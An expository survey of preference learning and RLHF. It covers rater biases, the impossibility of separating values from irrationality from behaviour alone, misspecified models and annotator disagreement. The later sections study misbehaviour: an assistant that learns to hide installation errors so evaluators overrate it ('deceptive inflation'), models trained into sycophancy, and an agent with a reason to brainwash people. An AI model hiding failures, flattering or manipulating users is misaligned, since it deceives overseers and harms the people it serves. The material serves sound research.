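### Length, confidence and agreement with the user

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β treats people's errors as uniform noise. Lowering β moves every prediction towards 50 per cent, but it can't represent a pull towards a particular kind of reply. Researchers have measured several such pulls.

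Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 PRISM participants. They compared replies to the same prompt, adjusting for which model wrote them, where they appeared on the screen, and eleven other features of the text. A reply one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. A reply one standard deviation more relevant to the prompt scored 3.7 points higher, and one with a standard deviation more refusals and disclaimers scored 2.1 points lower. Participants had filled in a survey about what mattered to them in a reply, but it didn't include length.

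People's preference for longer replies is probably partly real rather than a mistake. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the models in PRISM had instructions to keep their replies under 50 words, and a slightly longer reply may have been more useful. In written comments, at least 24 per cent of the participants asked for a longer or more detailed reply at some point, and at least 7 per cent asked for a shorter one. Those who asked for shorter replies also gave length less weight when they rated replies in other conversations.

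However, Chen and colleagues also found that people judged longer replies to be slightly more factual and informative. If people reward length because it makes a reply look better informed than it is, that is a bias. Ratings alone don't show how much of the 5.6 points comes from this bias.

The pull towards confidence is easier to classify, because it is possible to check facts. Hosking and colleagues had language models write in a cautious, uncertain tone, in their default tone, or in an authoritative and persuasive one. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, with instructions to look claims up on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers then carefully marked a subset themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of replies in which each group found a factual error:

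| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative replies, where the researchers found the most. The researchers had a hypothesis about tone, so they weren't neutral judges, but the gap between the two counts is very large. Hiring more crowdworkers wouldn't close it, because they err in the same direction. Assertiveness also correlated with scores for overall quality, at 0.68, although good replies may also sound more assertive.

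Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that people also tend to prefer replies that agree with them. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists sycophancy, an agreeable tone and verbosity among the features that correlate with human preference labels and that reward models learn to exploit.

*PRISM-X* tests the effect of training on such ratings. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the PRISM data. Two years after the PRISM study, 530 of its participants talked to these models and two others without knowing which was which. They preferred the fine-tuned models, which were also more verbose, more sycophantic and more relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward these traits in short tests but that the long-term effects may be harmful. Whether the preference for agreement is a bias depends on what participants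 would want after months of flattery, which a 52-minute experiment can't measure.

### Where the Boltzmann model fits

In a 2023 talk called *Optimized Misalignment*, the AI researcher Anca Dragan called the noisy-rational (Boltzmann) model "completely wrong" but said it can still be useful. It works best when one option is clearly better. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a reply with one that the same language model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced reply lower more than 97 per cent of the time, which is what the Boltzmann model predicts if β times the difference in value is at least 3.5.

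Ghafouri and colleagues say the standard approach is reasonable when people share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views about it, and use an interface that doesn't distort their answers. They think many RLHF comparisons meet these conditions, particularly those with clear differences in quality. They also accept that inconsistent answers can be informative. If someone chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind each time, it is reasonable to treat this as a weak preference for A.

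Some of the departures also disappear in some settings. For example, the regret and partial-return models make identical predictions when two clips begin in the same situation, run until the task ends and involve no chance.

Bias also has less effect on people's choices when the options differ clearly in value. Suppose a labeller has a β of 1 and overrates the longer of two replies by 0.5. If the shorter reply is better by 3, she will still choose it 92 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent without the bias. But if it is better by only 0.2, she will choose the longer one 57 per cent of the time, so most labellers like her will choose wrongly.

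## Can values and rationality be told apart from behaviour alone?

Suppose a woman chooses between cake and fruit every day and picks cake 70 per cent of the time. Her log-odds of choosing cake, the natural logarithm of 70/30, are about 0.85. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, this means that she values cake more by 0.85. But something other than her values, such as habit, might also pull her towards cake. If the pull simply adds to the difference in value, then

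log-odds of cake = (value of cake − value of fruit) + pull towards cake

and her choices reveal only the total.

| What she values more | Pull towards cake | Log-odds of cake | What an agent should serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake, by 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | Cake |
| Neither | 0.85 | 0.85 | Either |
| Fruit, by 1 | 1.85 | 0.85 | Fruit |

Watching her for another year would give the agent a more precise estimate of the total, but wouldn't help the agent choose between the rows. Each choice she makes is equally probable under all three hypotheses, so the hypotheses keep the same relative probabilities they had in the agent's prior.

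Even for habits that seem easier to expose, such as favouring whichever option comes first, behaviour alone can't show that the habit is a mistake. Swapping the options can show that their order affects a person's choices, but to call this a mistake we have to assume that she doesn't care about the order.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair of a reward function R and a planner p that turns reward functions into policies. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

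They make the agent's task as easy as possible by assuming that it already knows her complete policy, as in Christiano's lookup table, and exactly how the world responds to her actions. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. Her policy picks a single action in each situation, but a situation can include everything that has happened to her, so the model still allows for learning and behaviour that looks random.

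**Theorem.** For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

**Proof.** Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

The planner in the proof is strange because the person would behave the same way whatever she wanted, but the problem doesn't depend on that planner alone. Suppose she always picks cake, and the agent considers only two reward functions, one favouring cake and one favouring fruit. There are four possible planners: she might pick what she prefers, pick what she doesn't prefer, always pick cake, or always pick fruit. If she prefers cake, the first and third fit her behaviour. If she prefers fruit, the second and third do. An agent that considers all four planners equally likely therefore gives her behaviour a likelihood of 1/2 under both reward functions, and learns nothing about which is hers.

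The same thing happens with larger numbers. With N candidate reward functions and M possible policies, there are M^N planners. Whichever reward function is hers, exactly one in M of these planners produces the policy that the agent observed. To learn anything about R, the agent needs the likelihood

P(π | R) = sum over all planners p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

which has no value until someone supplies P(p), a prior over planners. The standard models supply one by putting all the probability on a single planner.

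### Degenerate explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann give three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy, although nobody would accept them as a description of a person. They use the following pieces:

- The indifferent planner returns π for every reward function.
- The greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each situation.
- The reward function R_π gives 1 for doing whatever π does in a situation, and 0 for anything else.
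- The negative of a planner treats each reward function as its opposite, so (−p)(R) = p(−R).

Christiano's weak chess player, who gives away her queen, shows what each pair would mean.

| Planner and reward function | What this implies about her | What an agent would do on her behalf |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | She wants nothing, and just makes these moves | Make any move at all |
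| p_g and R_π | All she wants is to make the moves she makes | Copy her |
| −p_g and −R_π | She always makes the move she most dislikes | Make any move except hers |

The third pair fits because the two minus signs cancel: (−p_g)(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π. The sensible explanation, that she wants to win but plays badly, can be reversed in the same way: she wants to lose but is bad at losing, so she sometimes wins by mistake. An agent that believed this would lose games for her as fast as it could. A Boltzmann model with a negative β has the same fault on a smaller scale.

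### How badly an agent could do

If an agent doesn't know which reward function is the right one, it might at least look for a policy that isn't terrible under any of them. There is a limit to how well this can work. Define the regret of a policy π under R as the gap between the best achievable total reward and the total that π achieves:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

In 2017, Everitt and colleagues studied an agent that sees only a corrupted version of its reward. They proved that for every policy, there is some reward function under which the policy's regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an agent that knows nothing about the planner is in the same position.

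The bound holds because every reward function has a negative. Let D be the largest possible regret, and let R′ be a reward function under which it occurs, so that the best policy scores D more than the worst. If the agent's policy scores at least D/2 less than the best, its regret under R′ is at least D/2. Otherwise, it scores at least D/2 more than the worst. Under −R′ all the scores change sign, so the worst policy becomes the best, and the agent's policy has a regret of at least D/2.

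In the cake example, D is 2, because one dessert might be worth 1 and the other −1. An agent that always serves cake risks losing 2. An agent that tosses a coin each time risks losing an average of 1, which is half of D and the lowest the bound allows. The bound is for the worst case over every reward function, including ones no human has ever had, so an agent with a reasonable prior would expect to do much better.

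### Watching her in more situations

IRL researchers already knew of other ambiguities, besides the usually harmless one about the scale of a reward function. One arises when the agent sees a person in only one environment. If she always takes the left-hand path, she may like what lies at the end of it, or it may just be shorter. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an agent can resolve this by watching optimal behaviour in a wide enough range of environments. (Some ambiguity can remain with less varied data even if the planner is known, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains.)

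Testing in more environments doesn't help in the same way when the planner is unknown. Suppose the agent moves the cake further away, and each extra step lowers the log-odds that she chooses cake by 0.05. She will choose cake and fruit equally often when the cake is 17 steps further away. If she has no bias, this shows that she values cake over fruit by as much as she dislikes walking 17 steps. If she prefers fruit, it shows how much further she will walk for cake out of habit. The theorem applies however many such tests the agent runs, because the policy in the theorem already covers every situation.

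Comparing choices made in advance with choices made on the spot still requires an assumption about the planner. Suppose someone chooses cake when it is in front of her but orders fruit whenever she chooses a week in advance. Many people would conclude that she really prefers fruit and that the cake tempts her. But she may enjoy cake and order fruit because she misjudges how she will feel next week. To count the advance order as her considered view, we have to assume that people think more clearly when they choose in advance, which is often reasonable.

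The agent may also create some of these situations itself, for example by showing her an advert. If she then buys the product, she may have learned that it is good, or the advert may have made her act against her own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent unsure which of these is true can have a reason to manipulate people. Suppose a person's real goals are hard to achieve, so the most she could score is 0.2. The agent could brainwash her into pursuing something easy. This would score 1 if the new goal counted as hers, and 0.195 if only her real goals counted. If the agent assigns a probability of only 1 per cent to the new goal being genuinely hers, brainwashing her has an expected score of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.195 = 0.203. This is more than 0.2, so the agent will do it.

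### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann mainly claim that preferring simpler hypotheses isn't enough to solve the problem this theorem raises. That preference often does solve the problem raised by similar theorems. For example, all the evidence so far fits the hypothesis that gravity will reverse next week, but we reject it because it is more complicated than the hypothesis that gravity will stay the same.

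They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs both, known as Kolmogorov complexity. A simplicity prior then halves the probability of a pair for every extra bit. Their argument has four steps:

1. Given any compatible pair, a very short program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair is much simpler than the policy itself.
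2. Given the policy, a very short program can build each degenerate pair. The indifferent planner only has to ignore its input and return π. The greedy planner needs a loop that finds the highest-scoring action, and R_π only has to compare an action with the one π would take.
3. So each degenerate pair is at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair, where c is the small number of bits that these operations require.
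4. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) requires only two minus signs, so the sensible pair and its opposite have almost the same complexity.

The third step alone does not rule out that a simplicity prior could identify the sensible pair, because a difference of a few bits can change the odds a lot. If c is 10, the prior could still favour the simplest pair over a degenerate one by about 1,000 to 1, so it might pick out the sensible pair if that pair were the simplest. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the claim that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones.

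The fourth step doesn't depend on that claim. Negating the sensible pair may add almost no length, because a program that looks for the lowest score is no longer than one that looks for the highest, and a reward of −1 for winning takes no more space than a reward of 1. We could break the tie between the pair and its negative by assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want. But a person might have the sensible pair in some situations and its negative in others, so we would also have to say where the assumption holds.

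This result depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. In a language that encodes the sensible pair as the single digit 0, that pair would be the simplest. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations above add little complexity, and admit that there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. This is not a serious weakness in practice, because every ordinary programming language has functions, loops and minus signs, and a language with a shorthand for what people really want would have the answer built in.

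Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones would barely affect the indifferent pair, which is hardly any slower than the policy itself. The greedy pair can be fast too. R_π would normally have to run the policy once for every action the planner considers, but a planner that can read the reward function's code can detect that it contains π and run π just once. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, since each degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would still allow bad pairs that use one degenerate explanation in half of all situations and another in the rest.

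### Is the sensible explanation too complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the simplest explanations that fit it. They present this as an informal conjecture. They can't easily prove it, because a formal definition of a sensible explanation would probably solve the whole problem of telling values and rationality apart.

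The first argument is that a sensible pair has to describe every bias in detail. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Besides the general idea that irrelevant numbers influence people, the planner has to specify how much they influence this person and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

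Next, they argue that a sensible pair contains information that isn't in the policy, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1974 experiment on a puzzle about gambles, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So anyone who divides a person's behaviour into values and errors adds something of their own culture and history. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to make this division.

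These arguments show that the sensible pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program that produces human behaviour, which is itself extremely complex. If people really do work by having goals and pursuing them with a flawed planner, the shortest program for a woman's behaviour might have the same two parts, and the degenerate pairs would be that program with an extra wrapper. We could also use the sensible pair to work out how far each of her actions falls short, which we can't do from the policy alone, but that doesn't make the program longer.

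The argument also seems to apply to physics. We normally explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. Someone could instead put the entire history of the universe into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. By the same reasoning, this theory would be only slightly more complex than the simplest one, but few people would conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, explains why the two cases differ in practice. If two physical theories make identical predictions, no evidence will change their relative probability, but this doesn't matter because we can use either to make predictions. Two explanations of a chess player can also make identical predictions, but an agent acting on her behalf will try to win under one and lose under the other. This is a good reason to worry more about ambiguity in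 values than in physics, but it doesn't show that the sensible explanation is too complex, which remains unproven.

### What she says and how her brain works

Asking her what she wants doesn't settle the matter, because speaking is also behaviour, and the policy already includes everything she would say in answer to any question. If she says "I wish I ate more fruit", she may be reporting what she wants, or she may be saying what she thinks sounds good. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, compares this to a dishonest politician's speech, which nobody should take as a literal record of the politician's beliefs. He notes that the result still holds if the agent knows the policies of every human being and has read everything they have written.

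Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and will win unless Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and, judging by the cards, expect to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and, judging by his confidence, expect to lose. Both explanations fit her call, even though the two goals are exact opposites here. The theorem is only about behaviour, so it doesn't rule out using evidence from inside Alice's head to tell them apart.

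If we could read Alice's algorithm, we might be able to tell. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and brains don't come with named variables. We would have to infer the mechanism from behaviour, then decide which parts of it to label "belief" or "desire". Favouring simpler explanations can help a lot with the first step but less with the second, because different labels can fit the same mechanism, and there may be no single part of the brain that corresponds to a reward function.

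People still assign these labels, and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about values and rationality that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong hopes that an agent might need only a few of them. If we told it that certain cases were biases and others were preferences, it might then be able to interpret psychology papers and novels, and work out the rest. In his pessimistic scenario, values and biases are too entangled for this to work. For example, he thinks the influence of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay is formally very similar to a matter of taste. An agent that generalised from a few examples could then make large errors on new kinds of cases.

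Armstrong wrote this before chatbots could discuss people's motives as fluently as they do now. Their fluency fits the optimistic scenario better, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because language models learn from text by people who already share the relevant assumptions. We also still have to decide whether to treat a model's account of a person's motives as the truth about what that person values.

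### Hume, Lewis and the principle of charity

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. The comparison only partly fits, because what a woman wants is presumably a fact about her, and a better understanding of the brain might reveal it. But whether an agent should respect her love of cake or treat it as a weakness may not be a factual question. Their framework uses a single reward function to answer both questions.

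Philosophers had studied a closely related problem decades earlier. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of each particle in his brain and what he would do in other circumstances. He asks how these facts determine Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis proposes six constraints, two of which matter most here. The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. The Principle of Charity requires us to interpret him as believing and desiring what he ought to, by our own standards, while allowing for errors that his experience would explain.

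Together, these two principles rule out all three degenerate pairs. The Rationalization Principle excludes a chess player who wants nothing, because she has no reason to make any of her moves, and one who always does what she most dislikes, because she has a reason not to make them. A player who only wants to make whatever moves she makes satisfies that principle perfectly, but Charity excludes her because hardly anyone has such a desire. The principles don't require perfect rationality, so a weak player can still count as wanting to win. Elliott argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis assumed only "a modicum of rationality", and that critics often misread him on this point.

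Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, also proved that assuming people are rational isn't enough to identify their values from their behaviour. Suppose a mother saves money for her children to use after her death. We would normally say that she wants them to flourish and believes that saving makes this more likely. But she will never observe what happens to them after she dies, so we can swap the probabilities and values she assigns to worlds in which they flourish with those she assigns to worlds in which they suffer. On this interpretation, she wants her children to suffer and saves because she believes that the money will ruin them. Each of her options has the same expected value as before, so the perverse interpretation predicts the same behaviour. Lewis keeps the planner perfectly rational and varies the mother's beliefs along with her values, whereas Armstrong and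 Mindermann get their perverse explanations by varying the planner.

Lewis again relies on charity to exclude such interpretations, this time favouring attitudes that are reasonable given the person's life history. He also favours natural desires, such as the desire for a long life, over gerrymandered ones, such as the desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday. This resembles a simplicity prior, but it concerns the content of desires rather than the length of a program, and it requires already having a view about which desires make sense. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis added that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic way". As Elliott explains, we have to interpret Karl's inner states by what they normally do in members of his kind, so a state that usually leads people to get what they want may still count as a desire in someone for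 whom it does not.

Lewis thought of these constraints as part of our common-sense theory of persons, which gives words like "belief" and "desire" their meaning. If someone proved that two very different interpretations satisfied all the known constraints, he would conclude that we hadn't found all the constraints. His view is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since they also think people use assumptions that nobody has fully written down, but an engineer who accepts it still wouldn't know what the missing constraints are.

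Charity also depends on who is interpreting. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, point out that three charitable people with different desires and beliefs would interpret the same person in three different ways. Lewis expected the objection that we would be relying on our own opinion, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a fair answer when the other interpretation is that a mother wants her children to suffer. It is less helpful for the woman who picks cake 70 per cent of the time, because it is reasonable to prefer either cake or fruit. An interpreter who cares a lot about health may decide that she really wants fruit, and an agent built on that judgement would stop her from having cake.

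## What does an agent come to believe when its error model is wrong?

An agent can't separate a person's values from their mistakes using behaviour alone, so it has to start with some error model. If that model is wrong, the agent usually still becomes nearly certain, as it sees more answers, of whichever of its hypotheses predicts them best, even if that hypothesis gets the person's values backwards.

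Suppose a woman prefers Y to X by 0.5, but X has better formatting, which adds 1 to how good it looks to her. With β = 1, she picks X 62 per cent of the time. The agent ignores formatting and starts out thinking it equally likely that she values X more by 0.5 or Y more by 0.5. Under the first hypothesis she would pick X 62 per cent of the time, and under the second 38 per cent. Each "X" therefore multiplies the agent's odds for the first hypothesis by about 1.65, and each "Y" divides them by the same amount. After 100 answers, the typical odds are about 200,000 to 1 that she prefers X.

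With few answers, the evidence may favour the truth by chance. The probability of this is 13 per cent after 10 answers and below 1 per cent after 100.

### Why the closest hypothesis wins

Write q(a) for the true probability of answer a, and p₁(a) and p₂(a) for its probability under two hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, each answer multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by p₁(a) / p₂(a). The natural logarithm of this factor measures the evidence in nats, where one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Over many answers, the average evidence per answer approaches

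sum over a of q(a) × log(p₁(a) / p₂(a)) = KL(q ‖ p₂) − KL(q ‖ p₁)

where the KL divergence

KL(q ‖ p) = sum over a of q(a) × log(q(a) / p(a))

measures how badly p approximates q, and is zero only when they agree. The hypothesis with the smaller divergence gains on the other by a constant average amount per answer, so its odds grow exponentially. If the agent has a whole range of hypotheses, with parameters θ, it ends up at

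θ* = the θ that minimises KL(q ‖ p_θ)

Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) worked out where a Bayesian learner's beliefs end up. White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) studied learners that simply pick the best-fitting parameters, as RLHF developers commonly do. It found that the estimate converges to a well-defined limit, which may or may not be the true value of the quantity one cares about. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) call this limit θ* and describe the distribution there as the "KL-projection" of the truth onto the model, meaning the distribution in the model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

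In the formatting example, the false hypothesis has a divergence of zero and the true one has a divergence of 0.12 nats. White also developed tests for misspecification, but no test on these answers could detect it, because the agent predicts them exactly. Someone would have to swap the formatting to expose its effect, as with the order of the options.

The agent's certainty is also a poor guide to how much it has learned. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that the posterior ends up centred in the right place for θ* but can have the wrong width. In their example, the model assumes that observations have a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 3, a range that the agent gives a 95 per cent chance of containing θ* will contain it only about half the time.

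### Noise slows learning, but bias can reverse it

Suppose the formatting has no effect, but the woman is more careless than the agent assumes. Her answers are then less informative, but they still favour the truth on average:

| What affects her choices | How often she picks Y | Evidence per answer for the truth | Typical odds after 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the noise the agent expects (β = 1) | 62% | 0.12 nats | 200,000 to 1 for the truth |
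| More noise than the agent expects (β = 0.2) | 52% | 0.025 nats | 12 to 1 for the truth |
| The expected noise, and formatting that adds 1 to X | 38% | −0.12 nats | 200,000 to 1 against the truth |

Unexpected noise still makes the agent overconfident. With β = 0.2, the agent typically needs about 490 answers to reach odds of 200,000 to 1 for the truth, but after that many answers there is still a 12 per cent chance that the evidence favours X. With noise, unlike with bias, this chance shrinks as answers accumulate.

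*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that an agent fitting a curve to data can assume normally distributed errors and still converge on the right curve when the errors follow some other distribution.

Bias reverses the conclusion only if it outweighs the preference. Formatting that added less than 0.5 to X would slow the agent's learning, as noise does. At exactly 0.5, the woman would pick each option half the time, and both hypotheses would be equally far from the truth. Berk showed that in such cases the agent's beliefs need not settle. Here the odds wander at random, so the agent keeps changing its mind but is almost certain most of the time. After 100 answers, the odds are at least 20 to 1 in favour of one hypothesis or the other about 60 per cent of the time, and after 10,000 answers, they exceed a million to 1 nearly 80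 per cent of the time.

### Missing constraints and long-term plans

An agent can also be wrong about what a person was able to do. Steinhardt and Evans note that if it thinks she could have taken some action when she couldn't, it may infer that she strongly values not taking it. Suppose a commuter never takes the bus because none runs when she leaves for work. An agent that doesn't know this will infer that she dislikes buses. Under the Boltzmann model, an even stronger dislike always fits her behaviour slightly better, so the agent's estimate of how much she values taking the bus will keep falling with each commute, unless its prior limits it.

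Steinhardt and Evans also simulated an agent watching Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last one. Working lowers her utility by 1, and the agent tries to infer how much she values finishing. Delay also lowers it slightly, so a fully rational person would start on the first day or never. One version of the agent assumed that Alice was rational apart from an unknown amount of noise. After six days, it was very confident that finishing was worth less to her than the effort of working. When she did finish, its estimate returned only to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed her whole sequence of choices to noise.

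Another version allowed that Alice might give immediate costs extra weight, a bias called hyperbolic discounting. It never became confident that she didn't care. Its designers had the advantage of knowing which bias to include, but the comparison illustrates how much damage leaving one out can do. An agent whose model lacked this bias might have cancelled the paper if it had acted on the sixth day.

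Long-term plans make it harder for an agent to identify the right explanation of a person's behaviour. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An agent that thinks she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. An agent that understands her goal could do better, but Steinhardt and Evans point out that even minor errors elsewhere in its model could bring its accuracy below 99 per cent.

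The same thing can happen with KL divergence. If the first agent gives the boring task a probability of 99 per cent every day, it loses about 1 nat over the first 99 days and 4.6 nats on the last. To do better, the second agent has to give her actual behaviour a geometric mean probability above 94.6 per cent. It could easily fail if it misjudges how often she takes a day off, and the evidence would then favour the theory that she likes being bored. That theory would also predict that she'd ignore a shortcut to her goal.

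A model that understood a person's goal might also better predict their other choices, such as which boring tasks they take on. Steinhardt and Evans consider this argument reasonable, but note that language models with no built-in grammar had predicted text better than those designed around the tree structure of sentences. They suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the person's values, which in this example are those about day 100, and concentrating on getting those right. To do this, the agent would already need some idea of which days matter.

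### Annotators with different aims

Developers usually train one reward model on many people's answers, without identifying who gave which answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but is missing from the learner's data. This could be the annotator's identity, her instructions, or a passing error of judgement.

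Suppose 80 per cent of annotators prefer A by 1, 20 per cent prefer B by 10, and nobody makes mistakes. On average, B is better by 1.2. But A wins 80 per cent of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 puts A ahead by about 1.4. The model treats disagreement between people as noise in the judgement of one person who slightly prefers A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which a chatbot for college applicants learns from its users. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions it less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

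With more than two options, the learner ranks them by their Borda count, after a well-known voting rule. The Borda count of an option a is its average chance of winning a comparison:

BC(a) = (1 / number of options) × sum over b of P(a beats b)

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every pair is equally likely to appear in the data, the learned scores rank the options in exactly this order. The main idea is that the best-fitting scores have to reproduce each option's overall win rate, because otherwise raising or lowering that option's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the two rankings agree. (Developers often add a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the order.)

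This can contradict the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank the options A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Sixty per cent of annotators prefer A to B, but B has the higher Borda count, so the learner ranks B first. The best-fitting scores predict that B will beat A 58 per cent of the time, but it does so only 40 per cent of the time. Without C, the learner would rank A first, even though everyone agrees that C is worse than B. Developers can therefore affect which option ranks first by choosing what to include in the comparisons. The learner could make this mistake even if A also had the highest average value, for example because the 60 per cent care much more than the others.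 Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

They also prove that the learner ranks options by average value if the hidden context adds independent noise to every option, drawn from the same reasonably well-behaved distribution. Random slips may roughly meet this condition, but the Pell Grant example does not, because some people care far more about information on the grant than about anything else the chatbot might mention.

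No learner could always recover the average values from comparisons, because comparisons show which option each person prefers but not by how much. It's also debatable whether average value is the right target, since it gives more weight to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Under the Borda count, annotators can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

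To test the effect on language models, they used a dataset from Anthropic in which half the comparisons are about which reply is more helpful and half about which is more harmless. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then measured how often each gave a higher score to a harmful reply than to a safe one, using "jailbreak" prompts designed to trick a chatbot into being harmful:

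| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Picked the more helpful reply on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They also trained models that predict a range of scores for each reply. When they ranked replies by the bottom end of the range, the better of two versions ranked the harmful reply higher only 13.4 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent. Ranking by the average of the range put the harmful reply higher 32.1 per cent of the time, which was worse than the ordinary model, so the improvement came from caution rather than a more accurate average. Caution suits this case because a helpful but harmful reply should lose, but it wouldn't help poorer students hear about the Pell Grant.

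A more powerful reward model doesn't solve the problem either. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider annotators whose pooled preferences form a cycle: each of three replies beats the next one two-thirds of the time. No set of scores can fit this, and the closest one gives all three replies the same score. A model that represents replies in more detail can distinguish more of them, which improves the fit, but this also exposes it to more of these cycles. In their experiments on three real datasets, a medium level of detail often produced the lowest error.

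### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People often judge an AI system's work without seeing all of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees an observation o, forms a belief about what really happened, and compares options by their expected value under that belief. The evaluator is Boltzmann-rational, which the researchers call an optimistic assumption. But the learner assumes that she saw everything. If each course of events always produces the same observation, then with enough data the learner infers

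G_obs(s) = the average value of what she thinks happened, given what she saw of s

instead of the true value of s. A system trained on this will do whatever looks best.

Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failed one −4, and a failed one with a hidden error −5, because hidden errors make the failure harder to fix. Not trying is worth 0. If installation works half the time, trying is worth 1 on average when the assistant shows errors and 0.5 when it hides them.

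The evaluator can't tell from an empty log whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she values an empty log at −2.5. Hiding errors then looks worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2.5) = 1.75, so the assistant learns to hide them. It would learn to show them only if she thought that more than 80 per cent of empty logs concealed a failure.

A system shows what Lang and colleagues call "deceptive inflation" when it scores better by making the evaluator overestimate its results by more than she otherwise would. The opposite fault is "overjustification", in which the system makes her underestimate its results by less, but makes the results themselves worse. For example, if a successful installation produces no output and the evaluator suspects that the assistant skipped it, the assistant may produce a long log that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues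 prove that if no truly optimal policy looks best to her, the policy that training on her evaluations favours must show at least one of these faults relative to any optimal policy.

The evaluator's judgements are reliable if she reasons perfectly and knows exactly which policy the system follows. But training changes the policy, so she might be right about empty logs at the start and badly wrong once the assistant has learned to exploit her belief.

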